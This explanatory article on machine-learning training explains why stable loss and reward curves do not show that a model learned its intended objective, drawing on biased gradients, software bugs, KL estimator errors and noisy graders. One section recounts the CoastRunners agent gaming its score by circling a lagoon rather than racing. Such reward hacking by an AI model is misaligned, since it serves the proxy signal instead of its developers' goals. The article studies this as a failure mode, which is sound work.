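# Why stable training curves do not certify that a model has learned the intended objective

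## What training curves record and what "stable" means

A training curve plots a quantity that the training program computes as it runs, such as the model's error or average score, against the number of training steps. Engineers watch these curves to decide whether a run is healthy. They call training stable if the curves settle, vary little from step to step and from run to run, and do not diverge. Training can be stable even when the model has not learned what its developers wanted, though people often take stability as a sign that it has. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as adaptation to whatever signal the learner currently receives, and correctness as agreement with an objective defined independently of that signal.

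### How a model trains

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes these numbers in many small steps. At each step the program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad according to some fixed formula. It then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Google's *FAQ* on tuning neural networks gives the simplest version of the rule:

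$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $\ell$ for the loss, $\nabla \ell$ for its gradient and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. More complex optimizers such as Adam rescale the step with running averages of past gradients, but their information about the task still comes only from the gradients.

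Language models begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports pre-training the largest of six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true, so if the text contains a false sentence, the false continuation counts as the right answer.

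Reinforcement learning usually comes later, and it replaces the fixed text with a grader: a program or model that scores outputs, also known as a verifier. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The documentation of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes several completions for each.
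2. The grader gives every completion $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, its standing relative to the other completions for the same prompt: $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. An update makes completions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. An optional penalty holds the model near a reference model, typically the one from which training started.

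Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem and the grader awards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, the others get about −0.58 each, and the update favors the first answer. If the grader had mistakenly given the 1 to a wrong answer, the arithmetic would be the same, and the update would favor that wrong answer just as strongly.

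The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of their largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The model works in a sandbox, uses a search engine or talks with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome. In practice, "successful behavior" here means behavior that the verifier scores highly.

### What the dashboard plots

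Training software logs dozens of numbers per step. Five of them carry most of the weight when people judge a run.

| Quantity | What it measures | What the program computes it from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How badly the outputs do under the loss formula | Model probabilities, plus target tokens or advantages |
| Mean reward | Average score of the latest completions | The grader's scores |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector, or how steeply the loss changes with the parameters | The gradient |
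| KL divergence | How far the model's output distribution has moved from a reference model's | Token probabilities under both models |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its bets on the next token | Token probabilities under the model |

Training curves are less self-explanatory than they look. In pre-training, a falling loss means better prediction of the text. In GRPO, the loss can stay at zero while the model changes at every step. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted a log line with a loss of 0.0, a gradient norm of 0.098 and a mean reward of 1.69. The advantages within a group average to zero by construction, so the loss is also zero if each completion counts equally and the program makes one update per batch. The gradient is still nonzero, and it is what changes the parameters. People therefore watch mean reward in reinforcement learning,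 but they can't interpret it without the code of the reward functions. In this user's run, the mean reward was the sum of 1.0 from a format function and 0.69 from a function named a "hint" reward.

KL divergence can be confusing for a different reason, which is that libraries measure it between different models. Hugging Face logs the divergence from the reference model, but only when the penalty for drifting is on, and it is off by default. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of another reinforcement-learning library, lists an approximate KL between the model before an update and the model after it. This second KL can stay tiny at every step even as the model moves far from where it started.

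Entropy is mostly useful as a warning. When it falls close to zero, the model writes nearly the same thing every time and explores little. The K2 Team saw this collapse when they applied their math recipe to their smallest model, and they responded by alternating math with coding.

Engineers also use the gradient norm to limit the size of updates. Google recommends gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 2, a gradient of norm 8 shrinks to a quarter of its length and keeps its direction. Clipping can therefore smooth a training curve without correcting an update that points in the wrong direction.

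### Five meanings of "stable"

The word covers at least five conditions, and a run can meet some of them while failing others.

In its most casual use, "stable" means that a moving average has gone flat. *Stable but Wrong*, for instance, averages the loss over 100 training steps in its language-model experiments before assessing whether it has leveled off. Averaging hides swings that cancel out within the window.

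A stricter definition of "stable" requires a small gradient norm. In basic gradient descent, each update equals the learning rate times the gradient, so a gradient near zero barely changes the parameters. This definition is the closest to convergence in the mathematical sense, but successful runs need not meet it. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's earlier report, documents a pre-training run in which the gradient norm drifted upward until about halfway and then fell, but stayed above its starting level. A small norm can also occur because the grader gives all completions for a prompt the same score. Every advantage is then zero, so the prompt provides no learning signal, whether the answers are all good or all bad.

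People who operate large training runs usually use "stable" to mean low variation between steps, and they count spikes. The monitor in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*, part of an open training framework, flags a step when the loss or the gradient norm exceeds the mean of the last 128 values by more than six standard deviations, and it reports the share of flagged steps over the last 10,000. *K2-V2* sets its threshold for loss spikes at five standard deviations. The OLMo-core monitor receives only the loss and gradient norm for each step, with no information about the content of the model's answers.

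Researchers who repeat experiments care about low variation between random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run, such as the initial parameters. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model four times on data with 15% random noise, changing only the seed. Two runs diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one stayed smooth. The smooth run alone would have made the recipe look safe, so the team went on to use 20 seeds for each configuration.

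The weakest condition for stability is that a run does not diverge. The same team counts a run as diverged when its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. A rise of 0.5 nats means the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 1.65. The run that spiked and recovered is stable under this rule, though a spike counter would have flagged it.

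*Optimization stability* means that the curves settle, vary little between steps and between repeated runs, and do not diverge. A claim of stability holds only for the conditions someone checked. Zhang, Ren and colleagues report that in their reinforcement-learning runs the policy kept updating and training did not diverge, but they had no strict measure of convergence and do not claim it. How stable a curve looks also depends on how often the loss is logged. Google shows a model whose loss descends smoothly when plotted every 1,000 steps but swings wildly when plotted at each of the first 25 steps.

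Stable curves also do not guarantee that training will remain stable. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) follows a reinforcement-learning run into which the researchers had injected a distortion.

In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, the early sign of trouble was a growing mismatch between the probabilities that the training software and the text-generating software assigned to the same tokens. Entropy and gradient norm still looked normal when the mismatch first became detectable, but all three were abnormal once the run collapsed.

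Good performance does not guarantee stability either. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while three algorithms were training a simulated running robot. PPO collapsed permanently and the other two did not, although all three had comparable scores beforehand.

### Three objectives and a boat race

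A training run can produce a high score even when the agent hasn't learned the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say that the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

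"Objective" can mean three different things here. The *intended objective* is what the developers want the model to do, whether or not anyone has written it down or can measure it. In this example, it was to finish the race. The *training signal* consists of the losses, rewards and gradients that the optimizer receives. Here it came from the game score, which served as a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the intended one. The *learned objective* is what the trained model's behavior promotes, including in situations absent from training. Judging by the model's behavior in the lagoon, that was hitting targets.

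DeepMind (2020) attributes the agent's circling to the points for hitting targets, which made circling the optimal policy, so a better optimizer would not have fixed the problem. A plot of mean score would have shown the agent rising past the human average.

In the boat race, the signal didn't match the intended objective. What the model learns can also differ from what the signal specifies, and either mismatch is enough to make the trained model wrong. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its specified objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They argue that this belief fails in practice even when the specification is perfect, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimizers stop short of the optimum.

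### Why the curve cannot settle the question

The reason that stability does not certify correctness is more general than any one failure. It follows from what goes into a training curve.

1. The training program computes every point on the curve from the data, the training signal, the algorithm (including the model's architecture and settings) and the random seed.
2. The intended objective is not among these inputs.
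3. Two situations that share the inputs and differ only in the intended objective therefore produce the same curve, point for point.
4. If the resulting model fits one of the two intended objectives and not the other, the same curve accompanies a success and a failure, and no amount of looking at it will tell them apart.

In symbols, the curve is $C = F(D, S, A, s)$, where $D$ is the data, $S$ the signal, $A$ the algorithm and $s$ the seed. The intended objective $U$ is not one of these inputs. Small random hardware effects also influence the curve, but they do not depend on $U$ either.

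Suppose two teams train the CoastRunners agent with the same code, seed and game. One team wants a boat that wins races, and the other wants to find out how many points the game will yield. Both get the same training curve and the same agent circling the same lagoon, but only the second team has achieved its goal.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if its readings during the failure match those of a healthy system, and structurally blind if no function of the available signals could separate the two cases. Training curves on their own are structurally blind to a change in the intended objective. Plotting the loss or reward on fresh examples does not help if the same labels or the same grader supply the scores, since the intended objective is still missing from the calculation. Detecting the change requires a separate check against the intended objective,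 such as whether the boat finishes the race.

Developers choose a training signal because they expect it to track what they want, so the intended objective influences the curve indirectly, through that choice. OpenAI notes in its account of the boat race that easily measured proxies often work well, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues grant that falling loss accompanies better task performance in many standard settings. A stable curve can therefore be evidence of correct learning without certifying it. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the signal tracks the goal, which the curve cannot show.

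In measurement, this is the distinction between precision and accuracy. A bathroom scale that reads 70.0, 70.1 and 70.0 kg for a person who weighs 68 kg is precise because its readings agree, but inaccurate because they are all about 2 kg too high. Averaging more readings reduces the scatter, called *variance*, but doesn't reduce the 2 kg error, called *bias*. Small variation between training steps and between seeds is a form of precision. A gradient can also be biased, in which case the parameters settle just as steadily, but at the wrong values.

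## How a biased training signal converges to the wrong solution

A gradient estimated from a batch of examples usually contains random noise as well as any bias. The update then looks like this:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\,\big(\nabla f(x_t) + b + n_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the true loss, which measures how far the model is from the intended objective, $\gamma$ is the step size, $b$ is a constant bias and $n_t$ is noise with an average of zero. At the correct answer $\nabla f$ is zero, so the bias moves the parameter away. The parameter stops drifting around the point where $\nabla f(x) = -b$, because the gradient cancels the bias there and the bracket averages to zero.

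### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$ whose correct value is 3, with a true loss of $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-3)^2$. The true gradient is $x - 3$. Every label in the training data is 2 units too low, which adds 2 to the gradient and turns it into $x - 1$. The run starts at $x = 2$ with a step size of 0.1, and the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 1. The update becomes

$$x_{t+1} - 1 = 0.9\,(x_t - 1) - 0.1\,n_t$$

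Each step reduces the parameter's distance from 1 by 10% and adds a small amount of random noise. After $t$ steps the parameter's average value is $1 + 0.9^t$, so it moves from 2 to 1 and ends up further from the correct value than it started.

The program computes its loss from the same faulty labels, so it records $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$. An unbiased run from the same start would move toward 3 and record $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-3)^2$. Both runs start one unit from their minimum, one above and one below, and approach it at the same rate. Because the noise is symmetric, the recorded losses have the same probability distribution at every step, and so do the gradient sizes. Nobody could tell from the two curves which run was biased, even after repeating both runs a thousand times.

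| Step | Average $x$, biased run | Average recorded loss, either run | Average true loss, biased run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.084 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.033 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.026 | 2.02 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 0.026 | 2.03 |

The noise leaves some scatter around the resting point. Each step multiplies the variance of $x$ by 0.81 and adds 0.01, so the variance $v$ levels off where $v = 0.81v + 0.01$, at about 0.053. If the team averages each gradient over 100 times more samples, the variance falls to about 0.0005, but the error of 2 does not change, and the true loss only drops from 2.03 to 2.00. Cutting the step size to 0.01 also reduces the variance, to about 0.005, and $x$ still settles around 1. Both changes are standard ways to reduce noise in a training run, and here they flatten the curve while $x$ stays around the wrong value.

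The curve looks healthy because the faulty labels affect both the gradient and the plotted loss. If the program had logged the true loss instead, the curve would have climbed from 0.5 to about 2, and anyone watching would have noticed.

How far a bias moves the solution also depends on the curvature of the loss. If the true loss is $\tfrac{h}{2}(x-3)^2$, a gradient bias of 2 shifts the point where training settles by $2/h$. For a flat loss with $h = 0.1$, that shift is 20 units.

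### What the theorems guarantee

In a real network the bias varies with the parameters. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analyze stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch method above, under a limit on the size of the bias:

$$\|b(x)\|^2 \le m\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \zeta^2$$

The number $m$ limits the *proportional* bias, which shrinks as the true gradient shrinks, while $\zeta^2$ limits the *additive* bias, which can stay the same size however close the model gets to the right answer. In the mislabeled example, $m = 0$ and $\zeta^2 = 4$.

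For small enough steps, and in the simplest case where the noise variance is at most $\sigma^2$ everywhere, they show that one update changes the true loss on average by at most

$$-\frac{\gamma(1-m)}{2}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\zeta^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 L}{2}\sigma^2$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. The negative term is the progress the update makes. Far from the solution the gradient is large and this term dominates. Nearer the solution the gradient shrinks while $\zeta^2$ doesn't, until the inequality no longer guarantees any improvement.

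Adding up $T$ such steps gives a limit on the average squared gradient along the way:

$$\frac{2F}{\gamma T(1-m)} + \frac{\gamma L \sigma^2}{1-m} + \frac{\zeta^2}{1-m}$$

$F$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. More steps shrink the term with $T$, and a smaller step size shrinks the term with $\sigma^2$. Neither affects $\zeta^2/(1-m)$, so additive bias leaves a neighborhood around the solution that extra training cannot shrink. Ajalloeian and Stich also show that this upper limit can be reached, by constructing a biased gradient whose resting point has a squared norm of the true gradient of exactly $\zeta^2/(1-m)$.

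They get a sharper result for losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat spots above the minimum. The excess loss then falls geometrically toward a floor of at most

$$\frac{\zeta^2 + \gamma L\sigma^2}{2\mu(1-m)}$$

where $\mu$ measures how steep the loss must be away from its minimum. In the worked example $\mu$ and $L$ are both 1, so the formula gives 2.05, against an exact value of 2.03. Large neural networks need not satisfy the condition, so the formula is better as an explanation of the mechanism than as a forecast for a particular run.

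Proportional bias is much less harmful. Suppose a fault halves every gradient, so that $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla f$ and $m = 0.25$. The parameter still converges to 3, at half the speed, and the bias vanishes there. More generally, if $\zeta^2 = 0$ and $m < 1$, the bias is always shorter than the true gradient. It can change the update's direction but cannot reverse it, so the method still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero. Engineers sometimes accept this kind of bias to reduce communication between machines, transmitting only the largest entries of each gradient. When Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier while keeping 1% of the entries, it reached the same training error as ordinary SGD, but more slowly.

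Noise can hide a small additive bias. In a 10-parameter test problem, Ajalloeian and Stich added constant biases of 0.001 and 0.1 to the gradient, with and without noise. The smaller bias visibly changed where the run ended only without noise, because the scatter from the noise was larger than the shift from the bias.

A biased run may also never settle. For example, suppose the true loss rises with a slope of 1 for all $x$ above 1, and the bias is −2. The total gradient there is −1, so each update increases $x$ and the true loss grows without limit. The curve in the worked example looks stable only because the true loss becomes steep enough to cancel the bias.

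Engineers often shrink the step size as training proceeds. This averages out the noise, but Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, show that even a careful schedule can't in general remove the bias. They let the steps shrink to zero slowly enough that the parameters could still travel any distance, and they allow losses with many minima and saddle points. If the loss is sufficiently smooth and the parameters stay within a bounded region, the parameters end up within $K\eta^r$ of the points where the true gradient is zero. Here $\eta$ is the long-run size of the bias, while $K$ and $r$ depend on the loss, with $r$ between 0 and 1. Reducing the bias tightens this bound, but less than proportionally when the bias is small.

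### Wrong answers from accurate data

Even with accurate data and unbiased gradients, training can also converge to a wrong answer if no parameter setting matches the process that produced the data. The econometrician Halbert White analyzed this situation in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Pre-training does this by minimizing the negative logarithm of each token's probability.

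White showed that, under fairly general conditions, the estimate still converges to a definite value as the data grow:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(z)}{p_\theta(z)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that generated the data and $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution. The formula is the KL divergence between them, so the estimate approaches the parameter $\theta^*$ that brings the model's distribution as close to $p$ as possible by that measure. Statisticians call $\theta^*$ the pseudo-true parameter. If the model can represent $p$ exactly, $\theta^*$ is the true parameter.

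For instance, let $x$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let $y$ equal $x^2$ plus a little noise, and fit a straight line by maximum likelihood with Gaussian errors. With enough data the fit approaches $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$. It predicts −0.17 at $x = 0$, where the true average is 0, and 0.33 at $x = 0.5$, where the true average is 0.25. A million more data points would make the estimates of the slope and intercept more precise, and analysts with separate samples would agree on them. The line still matches the curve's average height and average slope, among other things. White likewise allows that a wrong model may recover particular quantities correctly.

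This error can be detected from the data, unlike the one in the mislabeled example. A plot of the line's residuals would show a clear bend, and White derived formal tests for a mismatch between model and data. No such test could detect labels that are all 2 units too low, because a model that predicts values 2 units too low fits those labels perfectly.

### Faults in training software

Badly chosen rewards and graders with a consistent preference can bias a gradient. Training software can too, even when the data and rewards are sound. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. Silent errors raise no error message but produce a worse model or cause a failure much later. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for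 8%.

The main case is BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, it trained for about three and a half months in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The training software split the large layers across several GPUs, but each of those GPUs kept a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The copies were supposed to remain identical, but because of a bug in the optimizer, only the first GPU clipped the gradients for these layers. Whenever a gradient exceeded the threshold, that GPU took a shortened step and the others took a full one, so the copies drifted apart.

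The loss and accuracy showed nothing unusual. In slides about the work, Jiang and colleagues write, "Loss curve looks healthy." The developers noticed the problem after 10 days, and only because they were investigating a different error. One likely reason the curve looked healthy is that the program computed the loss with the mismatched copies in place, and the rest of the network had adapted to them. The trouble starts when someone merges the copies into a single file to use the model.

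To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. Comparing the copies directly would have exposed the fault early. The team's tool, TrainCheck, learns such checks from working programs and caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step.

In October 2024, a bug in the loss calculation used with gradient accumulation became widely known. Gradient accumulation imitates a large batch on a GPU with little memory by processing several small batches in turn and adding up their gradients before updating the model. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the total loss should be divided by the total number of non-padding tokens. The company's widely used Transformers library had instead averaged the loss within each small batch and then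 averaged those averages.

Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct loss is (20 + 90)/100, or 1.1, while the average of averages is 1.5. The faulty formula gives each token in the short batch nine times as much influence on the update as a token in the long one, and more data would not remove this bias. A model that predicted every token perfectly would minimize both losses, but a real model has to accept higher loss on some tokens to reduce it on others, and the faulty formula shifts that tradeoff in favor of tokens in short batches.

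A biased training signal is not visible in a single run, because the loss falls as usual. It becomes visible only when someone compares runs that should match. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, describes runs that divided an effective batch size of 16 into different numbers of accumulation steps. The loss was always higher with more steps.

Accumulating at higher numerical precision had made no difference, which was evidence against one popular explanation, rounding error. Unsloth then removed the division by token count, and the curves lined up, which identified the division as the cause. It also compared the trained weights with those from a full-batch run. The distance between them rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps grew, compared with 0.0068 from rounding error alone. These figures show that the runs reached different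 weights, but not how much worse the models were at their tasks.

According to Unsloth, a developer first found the problem in 2021, three years before it was rediscovered. Hugging Face acknowledges that the faulty default had been in its library "for some time."

Other faults eventually disturb the curves, but too late or too vaguely to help much. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a run at ByteDance on more than a thousand GPUs in which two operations sometimes ran in the wrong order and corrupted a few rows of the table that converts tokens into numbers. The loss first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by about 0.00001 on a loss of more than 4. An alert on the gradient norm went off after more than 3,000 steps, but expert developers worked for five days without finding the cause. Zhou and colleagues found it by comparing the two runs' intermediate results bit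 for bit, instead of comparing their curves.

*OpGuard* adds that two runs can have identical accuracy while their internal calculations differ. *TTrace* (2025), which describes another debugging tool, also warns that loss and gradient-norm curves can be ineffective for finding silent bugs. Even when a discrepancy is visible, developers need a second, correct implementation to compare against and must still find the fault by hand.

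Defective processors can have similar effects without any bug in the code. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied machines that return wrong numbers without reporting an error. These errors usually changed the gradients only slightly, but they could still lead a model to settle on different weights, and some caused visible spikes in the loss. Different weights do not necessarily make a model worse, so this is weaker evidence of harm than the BLOOM reproduction.

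### A penalty with the wrong gradient

In reinforcement learning, a gradient can be biased even though the number on the dashboard is right. The clearest case concerns the optional penalty that keeps a language model close to a reference model. The objective is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

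where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so programs estimate the divergence from the model's own samples. Many then differentiate this estimate automatically to get a gradient.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show why this is generally wrong. When the parameters change, the estimate for each sample changes, and so does the probability of drawing that sample. The correct gradient needs both effects:

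$$\nabla \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat{k}(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{k}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $\hat{k}(y)$ is the estimate from sample $y$. Automatic differentiation of the estimate supplies only the left-hand term.

In a small example, a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the model in training gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The true divergence is 0.37, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.20. Three common estimators, K1, K2 and K3, give the following averages.

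| Estimator | Formula for one sample | Average value (true: 0.37) | Average gradient (true: 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.37 | 0 |
| K2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]^2$ | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| K3 | $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1 + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Only K2 has the correct gradient, even though K1 and K3 measure the divergence correctly and K2 does not. Differentiating K1 adds noise to the updates but no penalty. K3, which standard GRPO uses, does produce a penalty, but its gradient is that of the divergence with the two models swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

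The swap changes the best policy only when training also includes a reward, since both divergences are zero when the models match. Suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.2. With the intended penalty, the best policy gives A a probability of 99.3%. With the swapped penalty, it gives A 91.0%, so the model chooses B about 13 times as often. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with K3 approaches the best policy for the swapped penalty. More samples per update brought a correct implementation closer to the intended policy, while the error of the K3 version leveled off.

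The practical effect depends on how far the model is from its reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems with little drift, the K3 version and the correct one had a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, and these two models started far apart. The correct version reduced the divergence, but the K3 version made little progress. The problem was therefore visible in a plot of the divergence in that experiment, where the divergence was the training target.

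*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests what happens to the training curves. Its authors trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems. They placed K1 or K3 either in the loss, where the program differentiates it, or in the reward, where the program treats it as a fixed score. Only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. They tracked accuracy on separate math problems during training:

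- K1 in the reward trained stably.
- K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried.
- K1 in the loss was unstable at several strengths. At a strength of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model trained stably but performed about as well as with no penalty, which is what a gradient of zero predicts.
- K3 in the loss trained stably despite its bias.

So only some of the biased gradients showed up in the training curves. *A Comedy of Estimators* suggests that K3 in the loss is stable because its gradient minimizes a divergence other than the intended one. Likewise, the biased update in the worked example was an accurate gradient for a different loss.

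Some stable runs performed better than others. At a strength of 0.05, the unbiased version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2% higher on math and 19.1% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than the version with K3 in the loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the relative gains were 15.9% on math and 3.7% on science.

These comparisons change both the estimator and its position, so they can't isolate the effect of the bias. A further experiment comes closer by using K3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the correct gradient. The 7-billion-parameter model again did better with this setup than with K3 in the loss alone. The evidence still comes from two fairly small models and one set of training problems.

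Tang and Munos consider the swapped penalty a bug because it comes from a term that programmers added only to reduce noise. Scaling that term changes the penalty's strength but not the average estimate, and removing the term eliminates the penalty. Some developers might still regard the penalty as a legitimate design choice, since it also discourages drift.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, gives a reason to avoid K3 even for those who don't mind the swap. K3's gradient can put unlimited weight on certain tokens, which makes the updates noisy and can destabilize training. In the two-answer example, the weight on B grows without limit as the model's probability for B approaches zero. DeepSeek adjusted the estimator to make its gradient unbiased. The stable K3 runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* don't rule out this instability in longer or larger runs.

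The uncorrected version is still common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the gradient wrong, and it recommends putting K1 in the reward until libraries change. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another repair, which logs the value of K3 but takes the gradient from K2. Given the same model and samples, the repaired and unrepaired programs report the same divergence estimate, so an engineer cannot tell from the logged number which gradient is training the model.

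## Random and systematic errors in automatic graders

Automatic graders reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. A program that compares math answers with a key may reject 0.5 because the key has 1/2. Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs, may accept a program that fails on other inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one test on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

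Some grader errors only slow training, while others bias the gradient and lead the model to a wrong solution. The reward curve can look the same in both cases.

### How pass rates set the direction of training

A pass/fail grader gives each completion a reward of 1 or 0. If a fraction $q$ of the completions for a prompt passes, GRPO gives each pass an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each failure an advantage of $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. GRPO therefore reinforces a pass more strongly when passes are rarer.

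Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask how much error this procedure can tolerate. They describe a grader by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers that pass, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that pass. The difference is known as Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has $J = 1$. A grader that grades by coin toss has $J = 0$, and a grader that passes wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative $J$.

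The average reward is TPR for correct answers and FPR for wrong ones, a gap of $J$. GRPO's normalization divides this gap by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the average advantage of correct answers is $J/\sigma$ higher than that of wrong answers.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. For small steps, and averaging over the randomness in sampling, Rad and colleagues derive

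$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. Every factor other than $J$ is positive as long as the model gives some correct and some wrong answers. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward 0, even if $J$ is small. If $J$ is negative, it rises toward 1, and if $J$ is zero, it has no tendency to move either way.

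The sign of $J$ determines where training ends up, and its size mainly affects how fast it gets there. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a grader whose $J$ is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path as training with a perfect grader.

The result has two limits even within the mathematical model. If the model being trained never answers a prompt correctly, $p$ stays at 1, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. With a KL penalty, training settles at a mixture of correct and wrong answers, and the size of $J$ affects that mixture as well as the speed of training.

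### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They ran each program against unit tests and flipped some of the results at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps and used 10,239 problems, eight completions per prompt and no KL penalty. They repeated each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems using unflipped test results. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of those problems.

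| $J$ | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of training changed where the equation predicts. Accuracy rose whenever $J$ was positive, barely moved when $J$ was zero and collapsed when $J$ was −0.1. The evidence that noise affects only the speed of training is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say the curves are consistent with a common end point but do not claim that the runs reached it.

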